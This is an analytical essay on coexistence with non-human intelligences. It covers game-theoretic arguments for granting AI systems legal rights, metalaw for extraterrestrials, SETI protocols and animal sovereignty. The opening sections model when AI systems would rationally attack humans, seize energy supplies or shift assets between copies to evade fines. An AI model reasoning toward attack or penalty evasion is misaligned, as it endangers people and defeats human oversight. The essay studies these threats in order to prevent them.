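### How trade changes the payoffs

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. If no court will enforce the deal, the buyer can take the goods without paying, or the seller can take the money and keep the goods. Each fears being cheated, so they don't trade. A court that makes cheats pay compensation removes the temptation, and each side ends up with 3 instead of 1.

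Salib and Goldstein reject the simpler option of one large contract in which humans and AIs agree not to attack each other, because nobody could enforce it. If one side broke the contract and won, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody left to bring it. But a court could enforce a small contract in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. The system would also need property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And because any offer from someone who may lawfully destroy the system is closer to a threat than a bargain, it would need the right to sue for harm.

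Attacking a peaceful partner earns 5,000 but ends the game, while trade earns each side 3 per round and can be repeated. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, slightly more than an attack would have earned. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side's promise to keep trading is now believable, because keeping it is in that side's own interest.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The evidence on relations between countries is more mixed. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In all these cases both parties were human, and neither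 could copy itself or expect that it would soon no longer need the other.

### How much trust and patience peace would need

Even with trade, mutual attack can still be rational, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the new game to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so each must trust the others not to go off after a hare.

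They expect the players to choose trade because it pays far more. They don't calculate how much trust this would take, but their numbers make it easy to do. Let *T* be the total value of trade to each side, and *p* the chance that the other side will trade and not attack. Offering to trade is then worth *p* × *T*, while attacking is worth 5,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*). Trade is the better choice only if

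*p* > 1,000 / (*T* − 4,000).

If *T* is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. If *T* is 6,000, it has to be more than 50% sure, and if *T* is 14,000, anything over 10% is enough. Peace therefore becomes possible at 1,667 rounds, but it takes much more trade to make it likely.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build trust by granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. The gesture would be more convincing then because humans would be giving up work that they could simply have taken. The state laws against AI personhood instead signal that humans are unwilling to grant such rights.

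Patience matters too. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and say that including it would in general just mean more rounds. That is true only up to a point, as another calculation that is not in their article shows. If each round counts for *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*),

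which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds. At 0.999 its total value never exceeds 3,000, however long it lasts.

How much patience a *d* of 0.9994 requires depends on how long a round takes. If the two sides make one such deal a day, they need to value gains a year away only about 80% as much as gains today. If they make one a month, they need to value them over 99% as much, and few investors are that patient. The same *d* also has to account for the risk that trade will end for some other reason. Even if both players are perfectly patient, a one-in-a-thousand chance per round that the partnership will collapse makes attacking a peaceful partner the better choice.

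### Wealth worth confiscating

The model fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, but in reality a trading partner becomes more tempting to rob as its savings grow, so successful trade can weaken the peace as well as strengthen it. Suppose that *d* is 0.9995, so that future trade is always worth 6,000, and that an attacker could also seize half of everything its partner had earned. After 667 rounds the partner would have earned 2,001, the prize would be just over 6,000, and attacking would pay. This invented example would come out differently if the gains from each deal grew as both sides became richer.

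Humans could also take AI systems' wealth without a war, by taxing them until their property rights were worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that few governments tax foreign companies or noncitizen immigrants this heavily, even though most of them cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the trade that makes granting them rights worthwhile.

Their own historical example suggests this reply is too optimistic. The Portuguese Inquisition persecuted rich merchants of Jewish descent, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. Portugal as a whole lost, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds and carried on. Humans, like the Portuguese, do not act as one. A ministry or company that seized an AI system's savings might profit while everyone else bore the risk of retaliation. Unlike those merchants, however,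 a moderately powerful AI system could threaten the state, which might make officials more careful or give them an excuse to strike first.

AI systems could also use their wealth to make themselves more dangerous, by buying weapons, political influence or research into their own improvement, so Salib and Goldstein would not give them a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their affairs fully private. They still think private-law rights would reduce the danger overall. Without rights, they argue, a moderately powerful system would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict. They admit that a delayed conflict could be worse if the system used the time to become unbeatable.

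The claim that such a system would attack anyway comes from the first matrix. Someone who thinks that humans could keep these systems under control, or that the systems would gain little from a surprise attack, has much less reason to let them grow rich.

### If humans have nothing left to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. AI systems might buy all the resources humans were willing to sell and then have no further use for humans.

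Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty needs a full hour for the same return and charges $300, so Alice hires Betty. In the same way, an AI system that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because controlling repair robots would use computing time it could spend on finding primes.

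The argument works only if human workers don't use up what the AI system is short of. It holds if the system is short of specialised chips, which humans don't need, but not if it is short of energy, which they need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that in the second case the system would do best to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages would be enough to live on. Betty can refuse to work for less than $300, but a human whose land would suit a data centre may not get to choose.

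Even if humans had nothing to sell, fighting them could still destroy a lot of resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AIs instead had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from war and humans only 8%. Peace would still be better for both, but humans might have to settle for little more than 8% and live much less comfortably than the retirees Hanson had in mind.

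None of this applies to a system that needs nothing from humans and could defeat them with almost no loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference to such a system. Their proposal covers the period before one exists, which they think could be long.

### What legal duties require

Once an AI system has money and contracts, it has something to lose, so courts can begin to impose duties on it. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding it to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and requiring it to keep records of how it uses its computing power. A court could fine it for a small breach and bar it from a line of business for a serious one, as happens to dishonest lawyers. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the breach helped the system gain uncontrollable power, since it might cause no immediate harm.

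A court first has to know whom to punish. A human has one body and a company has an entry in a register, but a software agent may exist as a thousand copies. If one copy commits fraud, it is unclear whether the fine should fall on that copy, on all of them or on the firm that runs the computers. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI system from another, though they suggest that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. Treating the copies as one defendant would give them a reason to watch one another, but would be unfair to any that had developed goals of their own. A colony with a group mind would be an easier case, since a court could treat it much like a company.

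A punishment also has to take away something the defendant values. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 1,000 to an AI system and regulators catch one offender in ten. The fine must be more than 10,000 to deter the system, but if it owns only 2,000, a fine can't take more than that. A system could deliberately limit what it can lose by moving its money to another copy before breaking the rule. Regulators could respond by requiring a large deposit before allowing it to trade. Fines would not deter whales, which have no use for money. Prison deters humans because they have a limited number of years to live, but a program that is paused and later restarted may lose nothing it values.

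Finally, both sides have to accept the court. Two humans in a dispute can usually find a judge with no stake in the result. In a dispute between a human and a non-human, a human judge belongs to the same group as one party, applies rules that humans wrote and may fear the public reaction if the human loses. Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems would need a right to due process, but a fair procedure can still apply one-sided rules. Some lawyers have therefore looked for rules that neither species would have to adopt from the other. Under human law, a non-human litigant would have to judge the courts by their record, and it would learn most from cases where the law was on its side and a powerful human stood to lose.

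## Metalaw: one set of rules binding both species

In 1956 the American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed metalaw, a set of rules for dealings between any two intelligent species. *Making Outer Space Legal* (Radulescu, 2025), a history not yet peer reviewed, connects the idea to the Cold War. The Soviet Union announced a satellite programme at an international congress in August 1955, and Haley gave his first talk on contact with extraterrestrials that November. Radulescu argues that a law for the whole universe also suited the United States, which wanted its satellites to be free to fly over other countries. Haley's proposal may still be good even if it served that interest.

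### Haley's rule

The Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you, works fairly well among humans because they need much the same things. According to *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), Haley thought that following this rule could injure or even destroy extraterrestrials, because humans would be projecting their own wishes onto beings with different bodies and minds. A human might, for instance, offer water to a thirsty guest for whom it is poison. Haley replaced the rule with "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them."

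In a table of earlier proposals, Freitas quotes Haley as saying in 1958 that it would be better to destroy mankind than to violate metalaw. In 1963 Haley added that no human spaceship should land on an inhabited planet until the inhabitants had invited its crew and the crew knew that contact would harm neither side.

A critic, S. W. Greenwood, asked what an astronaut should do if an alien wanted his vehicle, equipment and crew. Haley later allowed humans to protect themselves against "inferior beings", but that doesn't help with a superior one. George Robinson, a space lawyer, asked who would decide what counts as an injury. If humans decide, the standard is a human one again, and if the aliens decide, humans lose their say. Freitas adds that humans would have to deal with the aliens to learn what they want, and those dealings could themselves do damage.

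### Fasan's eleven rules

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan published a longer list, which in paraphrase runs:

1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule if obeying it would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent species have, in principle, equal rights and equal worth.
4. Each species may determine its own affairs.
5. Each must avoid harming the others.
6. Each is entitled to living space of its own.
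7. Each may defend itself against harmful acts.
8. The survival of one species comes before the development of another.
9. Whoever does damage must put it right.
10. Species must keep their agreements with one another.
11. Helping another species is an ethical principle but not a legal duty.

Freitas presents the rules in descending order of importance. The criminal lawyer and judge Bohlander reproduces Fasan's own wording in a note in *Metalaw* (2021), and it differs slightly. Fasan ranks the first three rules by strength, derives self-determination from equality, and then introduces the ban on harm as the first real duty. He gives the last six rules equal validity.

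Fasan starts from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that you should act only on a rule you could want everyone to follow. A would-be murderer fails this test, because if everyone murdered, he would be among the victims. Fasan then assumes that any species metalaw covers is alive, has intelligence with free will and empathy, can be detected by others, acts in three-dimensional space, and has at least some will to live. He also describes life as a struggle against entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder.

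The rules follow from these assumptions in several steps, as Freitas sets them out:

- Harming intelligent life adds to disorder, so the law must forbid it, and a species that suffers harm anyway may defend itself.
- A species with a will to live will not accept that it is inferior. Nor may it claim to be superior, because then every species could claim the same. All are therefore equal, and no equal may rule another.
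- Development is impossible without survival, so survival comes first.
- If nobody had to repair damage, the victims might retaliate by force. But a duty to repair cannot require the impossible, or require the species that did the damage to destroy itself.
- A broken promise harms whoever relied on it, so species must keep their agreements.
- Anything that acts in three-dimensional space needs some of that space to exist.

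The argument for equality is the weakest of these. Universal murder would defeat the murderer's own purpose, but nothing similar happens if every species thinks itself superior. Human nations have often thought themselves superior, with bad results but no contradiction. The reasoning also depends heavily on the will to live, which is at most a fact about psychology. Bohlander points out that Kant believed in inhabitants of other planets but never discussed ethics between species, and that Kant rejected using his imperative to support the ordinary Golden Rule.

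Freitas welcomed Fasan's list in 1977 but came to doubt its foundation. Elsewhere in *Xenology* he argues that Kant's principle can't hold between beings with very different orders of awareness, any more than it can guide human dealings with a beehive. He tried to derive the rules again from entropy alone, an approach he called thermoethics. Its appeal is that physics is the same everywhere, so even a being with no idea of duty has to resist disorder to stay alive.

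But every organism keeps itself in order by sending disorder, as heat and waste, into its surroundings. A complete ban on increasing entropy would therefore forbid living. Any milder rule would have to decide whose order matters more, and physics provides no way to do that. If the rule always favored the more complex species, humans might lose to the beings with higher awareness that Freitas had in mind.

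### A request for poison gas

Suppose newcomers settle in a valley where humans live, and ask to release chlorine gas during their festivals. The gas is harmless to them but poisonous to humans.

Haley's rule requires each species to treat the other as the other wishes, so humans should agree to the newcomers' request and the newcomers should drop it. Bohlander argues more generally that the two duties cancel out unless both sides want the same thing. The rule does not specify when either side may refuse to give way.

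Fasan's list does better at first, since its ban on harm counts against the festival. But the newcomers could reply that their customs are a matter of self-determination, which ranks one place higher. If the order is strict, they may hold the festival even though it harms their neighbors' lungs. Fasan can hardly have intended that, but his list sets no limit on self-determination. The exemption for suicide wouldn't help the people in the valley either, because it protects a species only from extinction, which a few hundred deaths would not cause.

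The list works best in a second version of the case. The newcomers can live well enough in sealed buildings, but they want to add chlorine to the whole atmosphere so that they can spread across the planet. The chlorine would kill all humans. Survival comes before development on the list, so the newcomers must stay in their sealed buildings.

Suppose the buildings are failing and the newcomers will die out unless they change the atmosphere. Humans need not accept the gas and the newcomers need not hold back, because either would be suicide. Both are entitled to living space and may defend themselves. Giving survival priority over development does not settle the conflict, because both species' survival is at stake, and nobody can repair an extinction afterwards. Fasan's rules therefore leave the two species free to fight when they most need a rule. Bohlander thinks that the right of self-defence,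 combined with the priority of survival, might even justify exterminating the other species, which would be a crime against humanity if humans did it to one another.

The right to living space suggests a solution only if there is somewhere else to go, such as better buildings or another planet. Fasan later cut his list to three rules. *Ihmisen ja tekoälyn vuorovaikutuksen metalait* (Raskulla, 2023), an article on metalaw and AI, gives them as avoiding harm, respecting each species' autonomy and allowing it living space. The shorter list is easier to remember but doesn't help resolve the problem of the failing buildings.

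### Bohlander's critique

Bohlander's first complaint is that only humans have ever contributed to metalaw. According to Raskulla, Fasan had an answer to this. He called his rules "intelligence-centred" because they give extraterrestrials the equivalent of human rights. That shows the rules are generous, but extraterrestrials still had no part in writing them.

Other proposals from the same period show how easily human habits get into supposedly universal rules. Freitas quotes three American writers on space law, McDougal, Lasswell and Vlasic, who in 1963 recommended colonising places "very sparsely inhabited by people of inferior culture" and setting up reservations for beings who could not learn complex technology. This resembles the reasoning of European colonists. Fasan's rules are much better, but they also rely on the assumptions that a species acts as a unit and wants territory, either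 of which could be wrong.

Haley and Fasan also assume that the two species meet as equals. Bohlander replies that even peaceful negotiations between human states depend on power, and that a side with no leverage gets little. He also doesn't think that advanced technology makes a civilisation kind, since Nazi Germany had excellent scientists. This example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but it doesn't show how often extraterrestrials would behave that way.

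Fasan could reasonably answer that he meant equal rights, not equal strength. In a well-run country, weak and strong people have the same rights. But they have those rights because courts and police enforce them, so this answer only works if somebody can enforce the rules. Bohlander's strongest point is that metalaw has no higher authority to settle a dispute. He considers compromise the only alternative to conflict, and Haley's rule gives no guidance on how to reach one.

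Bohlander slightly alters an example from Patricia Sterns, a space lawyer. In it, extraterrestrials who have won a war customarily enslave and eat the losers, and they expect their human allies to join in. The humans must either cause deep offence by refusing or give up their most basic values by agreeing. He suggests reading Fasan's ban on impossible demands to cover moral impossibility as well. But each side would then decide for itself what it found morally impossible.

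Raskulla defends metalaw by comparing it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not worthless just because nations disagree about values. The comparison is partly fair, but the Declaration gained much of its force from later treaties, national courts and public shame, and two species that have just met would share none of these.

Bohlander concludes that it is too early to write a law for the cosmos and that humans should first decide how they would act. For instance, they have not settled whether the laws of war would forbid destroying a ship that carried every member of a nomadic civilisation if the alternative were human enslavement. He accepts that metalaw research could help with such questions and that human rights law would be a good place to start. He also notes that international law can come to bind the states that created it. Metalaw could therefore still be useful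 in a smaller role, as an opening offer that the other species could accept, reject or amend.

### Machines as parties

Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, challenges metalaw's premises on different grounds. He argues that humans may well meet an intelligent machine before a living extraterrestrial, and that the machine might not be sentient, free or mortal as humans understand those words. He warns lawyers against relying on metalaw to restrict scientists who want to send messages into space, and suggests learning from the law on robots and animals instead.

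His doubts weaken some of Fasan's rules more than others. A machine with no will to live might not mind being called inferior, which would remove half of the argument for equality. It is also unclear what would count as suicide for a machine that keeps copies of itself elsewhere. His doubts affect the duty to keep agreements less, because a machine with goals can gain from a reliable bargain even if it feels nothing.

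Kamil Muzyka's *The basic rules for coexistence* (2020) applies metalaw to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is no longer anyone's property. Raskulla compares Muzyka's rules with Fasan's and reports that Muzyka keeps most of Fasan's list but allows for two differences. Humans would have created the AGI, and the two would share one planet and its resources.

The right to separate living space therefore becomes a duty to agree on how to use shared resources. Muzyka also replaces the rule that survival takes priority over development with one under which neither human welfare and expansion nor AGI independence and development may block the other. Humans should protect AGIs from malicious people, and AGIs should protect humans from harm by other AGIs.

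These changes suit the circumstances but make the rules less decisive. Suppose a farming district and a new data centre compete for water from the same river. If people would starve without the water, Fasan's principle favours the farmers. Muzyka still forbids either side to demand what would amount to the other's suicide, but otherwise he leaves the river to an agreement the two sides have yet to make.

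Raskulla thinks that AGI is more likely than extraterrestrials to share human values, because humans would have helped make it. But she takes AGI to mean a system that is conscious or capable of consciousness, and she sees no reliable way to tell such a system from a good imitation. Granting rights based on appearances could fill the courts with what she calls legal zombies. The safety case for contract and property rights avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on consciousness. She also notes that self-determination applies to humans too, so they could choose to stop AI from ever becoming conscious.

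### What scientists have agreed to do

The organised search for extraterrestrial intelligence has produced something much more modest. The current text, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June and replaces a 2010 version. The academy, an independent, non-governmental organisation, adopted its first such declaration in 1989.

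Most of the text concerns good scientific practice. Anyone who finds a possible signal should try to verify it, ideally with help from other observatories using different instruments. If they confirm it, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should also store the data in at least two places and seek international protection for the radio frequencies involved. Nobody should reply until the United Nations and other widely representative bodies have held consultations.

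The drafters argued about that last principle. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that a 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, an August 2025 draft used milder wording, and the next version said plainly that no reply should be sent. In a press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) called replying a decision that belongs to all of humanity. Few people have had a say so far. The drafters invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, and 30 did.

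The principles are guidance for people and institutions that take part in the search, who do not sign them. Garrett and colleagues explain that the drafters preferred to treat the text as a shared responsibility of the research community. It places no legal duty on governments, armed forces or a private citizen with a transmitter. A member of the European Space Agency told Bohlander anonymously that the agency would probably follow the earlier protocols, but Bohlander expects governments to take control as soon as they hear of a detection. The declaration also does not cover messages sent before any detection, so sending one does not breach it.

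Sterns argued in *SETI and space law* (2000) that the original declaration and a companion paper on sending messages gave metalaw a firm basis. Raskulla likewise sees Haley's and Fasan's ideas in an earlier version of the protocols. Those ideas are hard to find in the 2026 text, which gives extraterrestrials no rights and doesn't discuss harm, territory or what humans might promise them. A planned committee will advise on the wider consequences of a discovery. The academy has left the procedure for deciding on a reply to a separate agreement, so scientists who received a message would know to wait but not how the reply would be decided.

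## Separate settlement: its own territory and government

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a new kind of being asks for what Fasan later called living space of its own. Victor Frankenstein, a young scientist, makes a creature and abandons him. The creature learns to speak and read, but people who see him attack him or run away, and he kills Victor's young brother in revenge. He then promises that if Victor makes him a female companion, the two of them will go to the wilds of South America, live on acorns and berries, and never come near humans again.

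Victor doubts that anyone so desperate for company will stay in exile, but he agrees once the creature has sworn to leave Europe. Months later, with the companion half finished, he changes his mind. She has promised nothing and may refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. The pair may also have children, whose descendants could threaten humanity. Victor tears the body apart while the creature watches, and the creature goes on to kill Victor's closest friend and his bride.

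A separate settlement needs habitable land, a boundary, a limit on growth and some trust. The creature's offer does well on the first two, because the couple would live in South America on food that nobody farms, with an ocean between them and Europe. Neither the creature nor Victor thinks of asking the people who already live there. The offer sets no limit on growth, which frightens Victor, but he has more time than he thinks. If the couple's descendants doubled in number every 20 years, there would be about a million of them after 380 years. Victor also never considers making the companion unable to bear children, though he presumably could.

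Trust is the hardest part, because Victor has to create the companion first and will then have no way to force the creature to stay away. The creature also can't make promises for a companion who does not exist yet, let alone for their children.

Karel Čapek's *War with the Newts* (1936) describes two species for whom such a deal would not work. Humans find intelligent salamanders living in shallow tropical water, put them to work on harbours and dams, and supply them with tools and explosives. At first the two species hardly compete, because the newts have no use for dry land. But the newts can live only in shallow water near the shore, and their numbers grow until there isn't enough of it. Their leader announces by radio that they need more coast, and they start breaking up the continents to make it. Every new bay for the newts is land that humans lose, so moving the border would only change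 which side has too little space.

### Wild animals as sovereign communities

The most developed argument for giving non-humans their own territory concerns animals, which cannot ask for it. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose citizenship for domesticated animals, denizenship for animals such as pigeons and rats that live among humans without human care, and sovereignty for wild animals over the places where they live. All would have a basic right not to be harmed or killed for human benefit.

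Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, argue that rights protect important interests against common threats, and that sovereignty protects ways of life tied to a particular territory from conquest, colonisation, displacement and rule by outsiders. In their view, wild animals have this interest at least as strongly as humans do, because many can't live anywhere else. A Spanish hogfish on the reef off Belize or a swift fox on the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan needs a right to stay where it is without humans moving in, rather than a right to roam the world.

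Donaldson and Kymlicka would give this right to whole habitats, each shared by many species, rather than to individual species. Lions eat gazelles, but both lose their home if a mining company digs up the savannah.

Humans would have to stop building, mining and laying roads in wild territory, and stop polluting it from outside. The human population could grow only as far as already developed land could support it. Bailey (2013), in a review also titled *Zoopolis*, points out that no-go zones alone would not be enough because, by one estimate, humans already directly influence 83% of the planet. Humans would also need to lower speed limits, redesign cars and build corridors so that animals could cross roads safely.

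The sovereignty model goes further than protective isolation. A government that closes off an island to protect the people on it still makes the rules and can repeal them. Under sovereignty, the land belongs to those who live there, and a human government would have no more right to build a port on it than in a neighbouring country.

### Predators, suffering and borders

*Zoopolis* argues that to be sovereign, a community must be able to respond to the challenges it faces and provide a setting in which its members can flourish. Several critics think most wild animals fail this test.

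Cormier and Rossi's *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis* cites an estimate that predators kill between 51% and 82% of the Thomson's gazelles that join the Serengeti population each year. At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzees kill between 15% and 35% of the red colobus monkeys each year. Cormier and Rossi argue that if a human society suffered losses like these and could do nothing about them, people would regard its situation as a permanent catastrophe and would not call the society competent.

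Horta (2013) argues in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* that most animals are much worse off than gazelles. If a population stays level, only one offspring per parent survives on average. A pair of fish that produces a million young therefore loses all but two of them, mostly to hunger or predators. Horta concludes that wild animals live in "irretrievably failed states", since there has never been a better condition to restore them to. His argument is weaker for eggs and very young larvae, many of which presumably die before they can feel anything. But even if he overstates the number that suffer by a factor of a thousand, a great many still do.

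Horta also doubts that most wild animals form political communities. A herd whose leaders choose when to migrate might count as one, but many animals live alone or in groups where nobody makes decisions for the group. Animals that merely eat, avoid or compete with one another are no more a community, he says, than two armies at war. Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, makes a similar point about the savannah. Leaving a group to run its own affairs requires knowing what those affairs are, and it is hard to name any that cheetahs, gazelles, vultures and locusts share.

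Cochrane's other objection is that animals don't know where the borders are and will keep crossing them. Crowding also drives species from one territory into the next, and chimpanzees fight lethal wars with their neighbours. If each territory is sovereign, these are invasions, and humans who want to protect the existing communities will have to police them. Cochrane suggests, only partly in jest, that this may require a just war theory for animals.

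### Donaldson and Kymlicka's reply

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply to critics that a group need not already be a community to deserve sovereignty. People often create states for protection, and the citizens of a state may feel little affection for each other and share few aims. Donaldson and Kymlicka also say that borders can follow animals' movements, which are mostly predictable, and change when the animals' habits do. Wildebeest, for instance, follow the same routes each year, and governments already use such patterns to plan conservation.

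They also think the critics' standard of competence is biased towards what humans do well. Wild animals are better than humans at living within their means, while human societies use up their own resources and then take land from animals. Murder rates in some countries are also almost 100 times those in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer.

As Cormier and Rossi summarise it, the theory allows outsiders to intervene when a community has suffered a catastrophe, the help would preserve or restore its independence, and the community does not reject it. Those terms would let humans fight a plague but not abolish predation, which Donaldson and Kymlicka regard as a fixed condition of wild animals' lives. Stopping predation on the Belize reef would turn it into a zoo, with the animals kept in separate compartments.

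Cormier and Rossi are not persuaded. They argue that Honduras can reduce its murder rate, whereas gazelles will never organise a defence against cheetahs. They can imagine large sanctuaries where predators live on artificial meat and humans stay almost invisible, but they don't recommend trying this, because with present knowledge it would probably do more harm than good. In their view, this lack of knowledge is the real reason to leave wild animals alone, and it will no longer apply if humans learn enough.

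Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, tests the theory with an imaginary country called Husbandria, where marauders live by killing farmers, though never so many that the farmers die out. Even if the farmers came to regard this as normal, outsiders would still have reason to step in. Milburn doesn't see why this should be different for an island where stoats prey on rabbits.

The two sides are partly arguing about different rights. Donaldson and Kymlicka have the better argument about a right to keep bulldozers out, because that right doesn't depend on how the lions treat the gazelles. A right to refuse help is harder to defend for a gazelle that has no say. But the critics' position also has a problem, because independence would last only until outsiders believed they could run things better, as colonial governments often believed.

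### If the population can speak and govern itself

Several of these objections no longer apply once the population can talk and make collective decisions. Any assembly, council or queen with real authority would meet Horta's demand for someone who makes political decisions. Milburn distinguishes a state that has failed at something from a failed state, which has lost control and is unlikely to regain it. Human societies treat many of their members badly, but they can learn to do better. A non-human society that could debate and change its customs could also learn to do better, even if some of those customs shocked humans.

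A refusal of help would also count for more from a population that can speak. Horta compares wild animals that resist humans to a stray dog that fights its rescuers, and Cochrane says that animals can be mistaken about their own interests. Both are right that an animal's fear of a rescuer is poor evidence of what it would want if it understood. But humans could explain a vaccine to a population that speaks, answer its questions and hear its reasons for saying no. If it still refused, they could hardly attribute the refusal to fear alone.

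A minority that can speak could also ask for land of its own and secede. Cormier and Rossi point out that humans in the position of the gazelles could break away and form a state without their killers, which gazelles can't do. But someone would have to provide the land, and each new border would need guarding.

Bauböck argues in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?* that states are unequal in power but equal as authors of the treaties that bind them. Donaldson and Kymlicka have proposed forms of diplomacy between species, but Bauböck replies that these would still produce treaties between human states about animals. A non-human population that could negotiate and sign treaties would be an author of them, and humans could hold it responsible for breaking them.

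The objections about borders are harder to answer. A population that can talk can learn where a border runs, but crowding will still push it towards that border, and unlike gazelles it can plan an invasion. Its members may also disagree about where they want to live. Cochrane warns against treating groups as if their members all agreed. In *Frankenstein*, for example, the creature chose exile for both himself and his companion, but she might have wanted to live somewhere else.

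Horta also doubts that humans would keep their side of the arrangement. He is certain that they will go on building roads, enlarging cities and opening mines whatever philosophers say about animal sovereignty. A population that could complain in public and defend itself would be harder to push aside than wild animals, but humans have often displaced peoples who could do both.

### Reservations, autonomous regions and partition

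Studies of part of that record show how the design and timing of a separate settlement matter. *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (Dippel 2014) compares Native American reservations in the United States. Many tribes had consisted of smaller bands that governed themselves. When the federal government created the reservations, it put some bands together under a shared government and left others on their own.

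Dippel measured this forced integration using anthropological data on how politically united each tribe had been and historical records of which bands each reservation contained. Reservations that combined several bands are 30% poorer today, although their residents shared a language and ethnicity. The result also holds when comparing only reservations of the same tribe, so differences between tribes cannot explain it.

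The government may still have combined bands that were already worse off. Dippel therefore also used historical mining rushes, which led to more centralised reservations for reasons supposedly unrelated to the bands themselves. In a 2013 version of the study, the income gap appeared in 2000 but not in 1990. Dippel linked this change to policies in the late 1980s that increased conflict between the formerly separate bands, so the harm from a bad design can apparently take a century to appear.

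Dippel compared the reservations with one another, not with what the bands would have had if settlers had left them alone, so the study doesn't make the reservations a model for a fair settlement. But it does illustrate a mistake humans could make when deciding where a non-human population should live. They might see one species and set up one government, when the residents see themselves as many peoples who are hostile to each other. The safest course would be to ask the residents who wants to live under the same government. The analogy fails for a species with a group mind, which might have no such divisions, and income would be a poor measure of success for creatures that don't use money.

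A second body of research is about autonomy, in which a group runs its own region inside a larger state. Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015), in *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict*, analysed ethnic groups around the world since the Second World War. Decentralising power had a significant effect in preventing conflict where there had been none before. After a conflict, autonomy alone might come too late, but it could still help if the group also received a share of power in the central government.

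Autonomy's effect on conflict is hard to measure because governments may offer it mainly to groups that already seem likely to rebel. A simple comparison could then make autonomy look useless or even harmful. Cederman and colleagues tried to correct for this using colonial history, since French rule relied on decentralised government much less often than British rule did. With this correction, autonomy appeared more peaceful than simple comparisons suggest. The method assumes that colonial history affected later conflicts only through autonomy, which is a strong assumption because the two empires also left behind different laws, schools and armies.

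The most useful lesson from human cases for a non-human population is that a settlement offered before the first serious fight has a better chance of working than one offered to end it. Human cases are less helpful on what to do after a fight, because the remedy that worked was a share in the central government. A species that had just fought humans might not want to share a government with them, and humans might be unwilling to offer it.

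Autonomy can also replace one conflict with another. *Territorial autonomy and the tradeoff between civil and communal violence* (Juon, 2024) reports that autonomy may reduce rebellions against the state while increasing violence between groups inside the region, who now have a local government to fight over. An inclusive central government reduces this risk. Some humans would probably be living on any land that was handed over, and they would become the local minority. The agreement would have to specify whether they could stay and who would protect them.

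*The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?* (Juon and Bochsler, 2023) adds that autonomy becomes riskier when the larger state is changing its form of government. During such transitions, autonomous groups are more likely to mobilise and governments are more likely to make concessions, but violence is also more likely to escalate if they make none. A non-human settlement next to a collapsing human state would have similar reasons to press its demands while it could.

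Partition goes further than autonomy by creating two states. When Britain divided India in 1947, more than ten million people fled across the new borders and hundreds of thousands died, and India and Pakistan have fought several wars since. Much of the immediate suffering came from drawing a line through towns where Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs already lived side by side. A newly arrived or newly created species would not yet live among humans, which favours settling it separately at the start, since separation would cause more suffering with every year the two populations spent as neighbours. But one partition cannot show how others would turn out, and in India both populations had the same bodily needs and plenty of land that suited them.

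### How fast a territory fills up

A population that starts out using 1% of its territory must grow a hundredfold to fill it, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. How long the territory lasts depends only on how quickly the population doubles.

| Time to double | From 1% to full | From one-eighth to full | Time gained by doubling the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 133 years | 60 years | 20 years |
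| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 1 month | under 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |

As the last column shows, a generous grant of land would only delay the problem. Twice as much territory would give the population room for only one more doubling. Even a hundred times as much would only double the time until it was full, from under seven months to just over thirteen in the fastest case.

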